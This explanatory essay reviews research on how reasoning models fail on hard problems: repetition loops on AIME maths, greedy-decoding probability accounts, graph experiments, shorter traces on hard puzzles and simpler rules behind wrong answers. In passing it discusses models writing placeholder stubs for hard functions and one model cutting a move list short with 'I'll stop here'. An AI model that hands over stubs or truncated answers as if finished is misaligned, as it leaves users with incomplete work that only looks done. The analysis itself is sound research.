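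Researchers have found that some models repeat the same text on hard problems, some write less than on easier problems, and some apply a simpler rule than the task requires. Researchers have explained the repetition in the most detail, and their explanation may also apply to placeholders.

### Loops on contest mathematics

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. For each problem, a model wrote 20 responses at each of six temperatures, from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

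All nine models looped at low temperatures, and larger models looped less. When the models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), 76% of the responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Both were "students" that had learned to reason by imitating traces written by a larger "teacher", DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. Another student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly wouldn't loop more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning.

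Models looped more often on harder problems. For each model, the researchers ranked the problems by how often it solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared how often it looped on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Every other model except Phi-4-reasoning showed the same pattern.

In one problem, the letters A to L form six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair and never stopped. When the researchers gave its teacher model the same text up to the start of the final loop, the teacher made substantial progress. Both models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

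A loop like this usually runs until the software cuts it off, so the response has no answer and fails even a format check. In this respect, it is more like the runaway TypeScript programs than the empty lists.

### Why an easy step can beat the right one

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text continues with the correct next step 90% of the time and restates a known fact 10% of the time. Restating a fact is easy to learn because it works the same way in every problem. The correct step depends on the problem, and the model can't identify which of 20 possible steps is correct. Training therefore leads it to split the 90% evenly among them, giving each 4.5%. The restatement keeps its 10%, so it is the most probable single step.

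A model that chooses greedily therefore restates the fact every time, although the training text does so only one time in ten. If restating the fact leaves the model facing the same choice, it restates the fact again and gets stuck in a loop.

Pipis and colleagues state this as a proposition. They assume *n* equally common kinds of context, each with its own right hard action, and one easy action shared by all of them. In every context, the training text contains the right hard action with probability 1 − *p* and the easy action with probability *p*. The learner can't distinguish the contexts, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. The best fit to the training text gives the easy action probability *p* and each hard action probability (1 − *p*)/*n*, because those are their overall frequencies.

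The easy action, which has probability *p*, is the most probable when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps the model confuses with one another. If *p* is 10%, this happens when *n* is more than nine.

| Steps the model can't tell apart | Probability of each | Probability of the easy step | Greedy choice takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | the right step |
| 5 | 18% | 10% | one of the five |
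| 9 | 10% | 10% | a tie |
| 20 | 4.5% | 10% | the easy step |
| 100 | 0.9% | 10% | the easy step |

The proposition assumes an extreme case in which the model can't use the context at all, every hard action is equally common, and training finds the best possible fit. A real model can usually get some information about the right step from the context. Pipis and colleagues expect a milder version of the same effect whenever a model confuses several plausible steps, whether because it is too small or because training failed to find a better solution.

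This effect has been called risk aversion, but the mathematics doesn't require the model to avoid or prefer anything. The easy step is more likely than the right one because its probability is concentrated on one option, while the right step's probability is divided among several.

### Testing the account on small graphs

Real reasoning steps are hard to count, so Pipis and colleagues built a task in which every step is a move on a graph. A start node leads to a central node with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one branch. Each training example lists the connections, names the start and the goal, and shows a walk between them. At every node, the walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

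The only hard choice is at the central node, since every other node has a single way forward. A model that can't tell the branches apart should give each one a probability of 0.7/5, or 0.14. This is less than the 0.3 for jumping back, so a model that always picks the most likely step should go back and forth between the start and the center.

A transformer with about 85 million parameters, trained from scratch, did roughly that. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, although picking a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. (This and the other graph results come from models the researchers retrained after correcting a data-handling error.) When the branches were shorter, the model learned to pick the right one, and the loops almost disappeared. The training walks jumped back to the start equally often in both versions, so the harder choice must have caused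 the loops.

Raising the temperature removed most of the looping on the harder graph, but accuracy rose only to about the level of random guessing. The 20-step example shows why. Sampling takes the easy step 10% of the time, the right step 4.5% of the time, and a wrong step the remaining 85.5% of the time, so it escapes the loop but usually makes no useful progress.

Sampling works better if the model can recover from a wrong turn. In another version, the training walks sometimes took a wrong branch and then started again. At a temperature of 1, the model trained on these walks reached the goal 72% of the time, and its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a stopgap because it doesn't correct the model's faulty probabilities. At high temperatures, the student models on the AIME problems also wrote much longer responses than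 their teacher, even though they had largely stopped looping.

Loops can also arise without a hard step. In a third version, the training walks picked a branch at random, followed it to the end and started again if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each branch a 20% probability. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the branches it favored on one visit tended to remain the most likely on the next. With greedy choice, which always takes the most likely branch, the model kept going down the same branches, and only 44% of walks reached the goal. At higher temperatures about 99% did, and the walks weren't longer than they should be. Training on walks that favored untried branches also fixed the problem, even with greedy choice.

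Similarly, on an AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

Once a model starts repeating a passage, each repetition tends to raise the probability it assigns to continuing that passage. In the graph task, one pure loop per thousand training examples was enough to make the probability of jumping back rise toward 1 as a loop went on.

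### From loops to placeholders

Pipis and colleagues studied only loops, so applying this account to placeholders is an inference. But placeholders, like the easy step, fit almost any context, while the right first line of a route planner depends on the problem. If a model can't tell which of many first lines a hard function needs, it divides probability among them, while `pass` keeps whatever share it had in the training text.

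With greedy decoding, the model would then write stubs for hard functions and real code for easy ones, even if stubs were equally common for both in the training text. This could help explain the stubs in the C++ code that models wrote with greedy decoding in Mahmud and colleagues' study. It is compatible with the researchers' explanation that the requirements were incomplete, because missing details would make the next line harder to predict. A proper test would compare the probabilities at the start of each function body.

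The account predicts a different result for sampling. The easy step keeps its 10% probability no matter how many hard steps the model confuses, so a harder task would make the real attempts worse, as in the earlier retry example, but wouldn't make stubs more common.

If the check accepts only the placeholder (10% of attempts) and the right step (4.5%), a retry loop would still return the placeholder 69% of the time, compared with 10% if the model knew the right step.

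There are two reasons for caution. First, the easy step must already be fairly probable at that point, but finished code may contain few function bodies that consist only of `pass`. Second, a step that causes a loop returns the model to the same choice and so gives it more chances to escape, at least with sampling, whereas a placeholder ends the work and may leave the model no further chance.

### Fewer tokens on harder puzzles

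A model can also stop early. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) reported that reasoning models wrote shorter traces once puzzles passed a certain difficulty. The study used four kinds of puzzle whose size could be varied. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using three pegs in total, one disk at a time and without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

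The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek. The researchers kept only responses in the required format, then used a simulator to check the moves. The accuracy figures therefore measure how often a well-formed answer was also right.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, reaching almost zero at a size that depended on the model. The models used more reasoning tokens as difficulty rose, then fewer as they approached that size, although most traces were well below the token limit. The drop in tokens was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

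The researchers also checked the partial solutions inside Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the right one late. On the hardest, it never found one and often stuck to an early mistake. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help on the two puzzles where they tried it, the Tower of Hanoi and one that involves swapping checkers. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

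Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. The most damaging objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted every answer as a failure. Those results don't measure reasoning, and a short trace might even mean that the model had detected that the puzzle was unsolvable. However, the objection doesn't apply to the smaller puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

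The second objection is that a full list of moves may not fit within the output limit. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so the list for 13 would not fit within a limit of 64,000. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks, and the list for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens.

Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short before they had to. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model gave an incomplete answer and wrote that the pattern continues, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But one quotation doesn't show how often this happened in the original experiment.

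Small slips could account for some of the wrong answers. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, independently, it has about an 8% chance of writing 2,550 tokens without an error. Lawsen objects to this kind of calculation because it assumes a model can't adapt to its own limits. Small slips also wouldn't explain why the traces got shorter.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of the list of 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen describes the test as preliminary and too small for firm statistics. The result suggests that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out step by step, as the original task required. The puzzle is also such a common programming exercise that they may have memorized the program.

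The reply weakens the claim that the models had reached a basic limit of reasoning, but there is still no settled explanation for the shorter traces on solvable puzzles. The models in the dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so their results aren't a good guide to how newer models behave.

### What the length of a trace measures

Shojaee and colleagues call the number of reasoning tokens "reasoning effort", which makes a falling count sound like giving up. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of a trace follows the difficulty of the problem at all. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had taken to find the shortest path. The number of steps A\* needs gave them an exact measure of difficulty for any new maze.

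On new mazes made by the same method as the training mazes, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces were longer when A\* needed more steps. On mazes made by some other methods, trace length was unrelated to the number of steps A\* needed.

The easiest test was a grid with no walls. The model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases, and in some of the others it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Such a grid is trivial to cross but looks very different from the training mazes. Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a trace depends on how close a problem is to the training data rather than on how much work it requires.

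They tested one small model that learned to imitate the traces of a search algorithm. The models in the puzzle experiments are far larger, and at least some learned from rewards for correct answers, so their traces may follow difficulty more closely. Shojaee and colleagues raise a similar possibility, though. They found that Claude could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and they suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

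Loops are another reason not to treat a trace's length as a measure of effort. A looping trace can be as long as the limit allows and make no progress after the first page. A short trace is just as ambiguous, since the model may have stopped too soon, recalled the answer or recognized that the puzzle is impossible. Telling these cases apart requires reading the trace or checking its steps.

### Whether wrong answers are simpler

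If models fall back on easy steps when a problem is hard, their wrong answers might follow simpler rules than the right answers do. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in both people and models, using a set of colored-grid puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Any colored grid is a well-formed answer, even if it is wrong.

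For each wrong answer, a language model made small edits to a program for the correct rule. The researchers ran every edited program and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. The edits could shorten a program but never lengthen it, so some shortening was inevitable. To measure how much, the researchers repeated the procedure using the correct answers as targets.

The human data came from more than 1,700 people. On the puzzles with handwritten programs, the programs that matched people's wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5.2% in the control. In one puzzle, the correct rule colors the least common shape red. The most common wrong answer matched a program that colors the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

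The researchers also tested two open models, one of them at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. For the 56 puzzles where people and every model made mistakes, the last column shows how much shorter the programs behind errors were than those in the control.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Errors that a program reproduced | Extra shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |
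| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |

In both people and models, errors were associated with simpler rules. The three GPT-OSS rows are the most informative because they compare the same model at different amounts of reasoning. The model's errors followed simpler rules when it reasoned less.

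Of the errors that the method could reproduce, about 40% of Qwen's and 20% of GPT-OSS's at the low setting followed a rule that works for some of the examples but not all, compared with 21% of people's. Such an answer is closer to a weak output than to a placeholder. If the solver had to submit the rule as a program, software could easily catch the error by running the program on the examples. Only 7% of Qwen's reproducible errors, and fewer of the others', came from rules that fit every example.

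The method reproduced only about half of the errors, and the rest may not be simplifications. It looked only for programs within a few edits of the correct one, so it would usually have missed errors based on a longer or completely different rule. LeGris and colleagues also note that a program that reproduces an answer isn't a description of how the person or model arrived at it.

Evidence from ordinary programming is weaker. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) had six models solve 1,651 contest problems in five programming languages, and compared the length and number of branches of the models' code with those of human solutions. On the hardest problems, the models' code looked much simpler, but most models solved only a few of them. GPT-4.1-mini solved the most, and its code was much closer to its usual complexity. Nogueira and colleagues therefore attribute the apparent simplicity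 to small samples.

Their comparison covered only programs that passed every test, so it couldn't have resolved the question about wrong answers anyway. They excluded failing programs because wrong code can look clean just by doing less.

They read about 30 failed programs of each type by hand. The models had often misread or oversimplified the problem, or tried every possible combination when a faster method existed. In one problem, two players take turns choosing dishes, each trying to end up happier than the other. The right strategy ranks the dishes by the sum of the two players' scores, because taking a dish also denies it to the opponent. The model ranked them by the difference, which ignores half of the problem. Its program is exactly as long as the correct one would be, with a minus sign in place of a plus.
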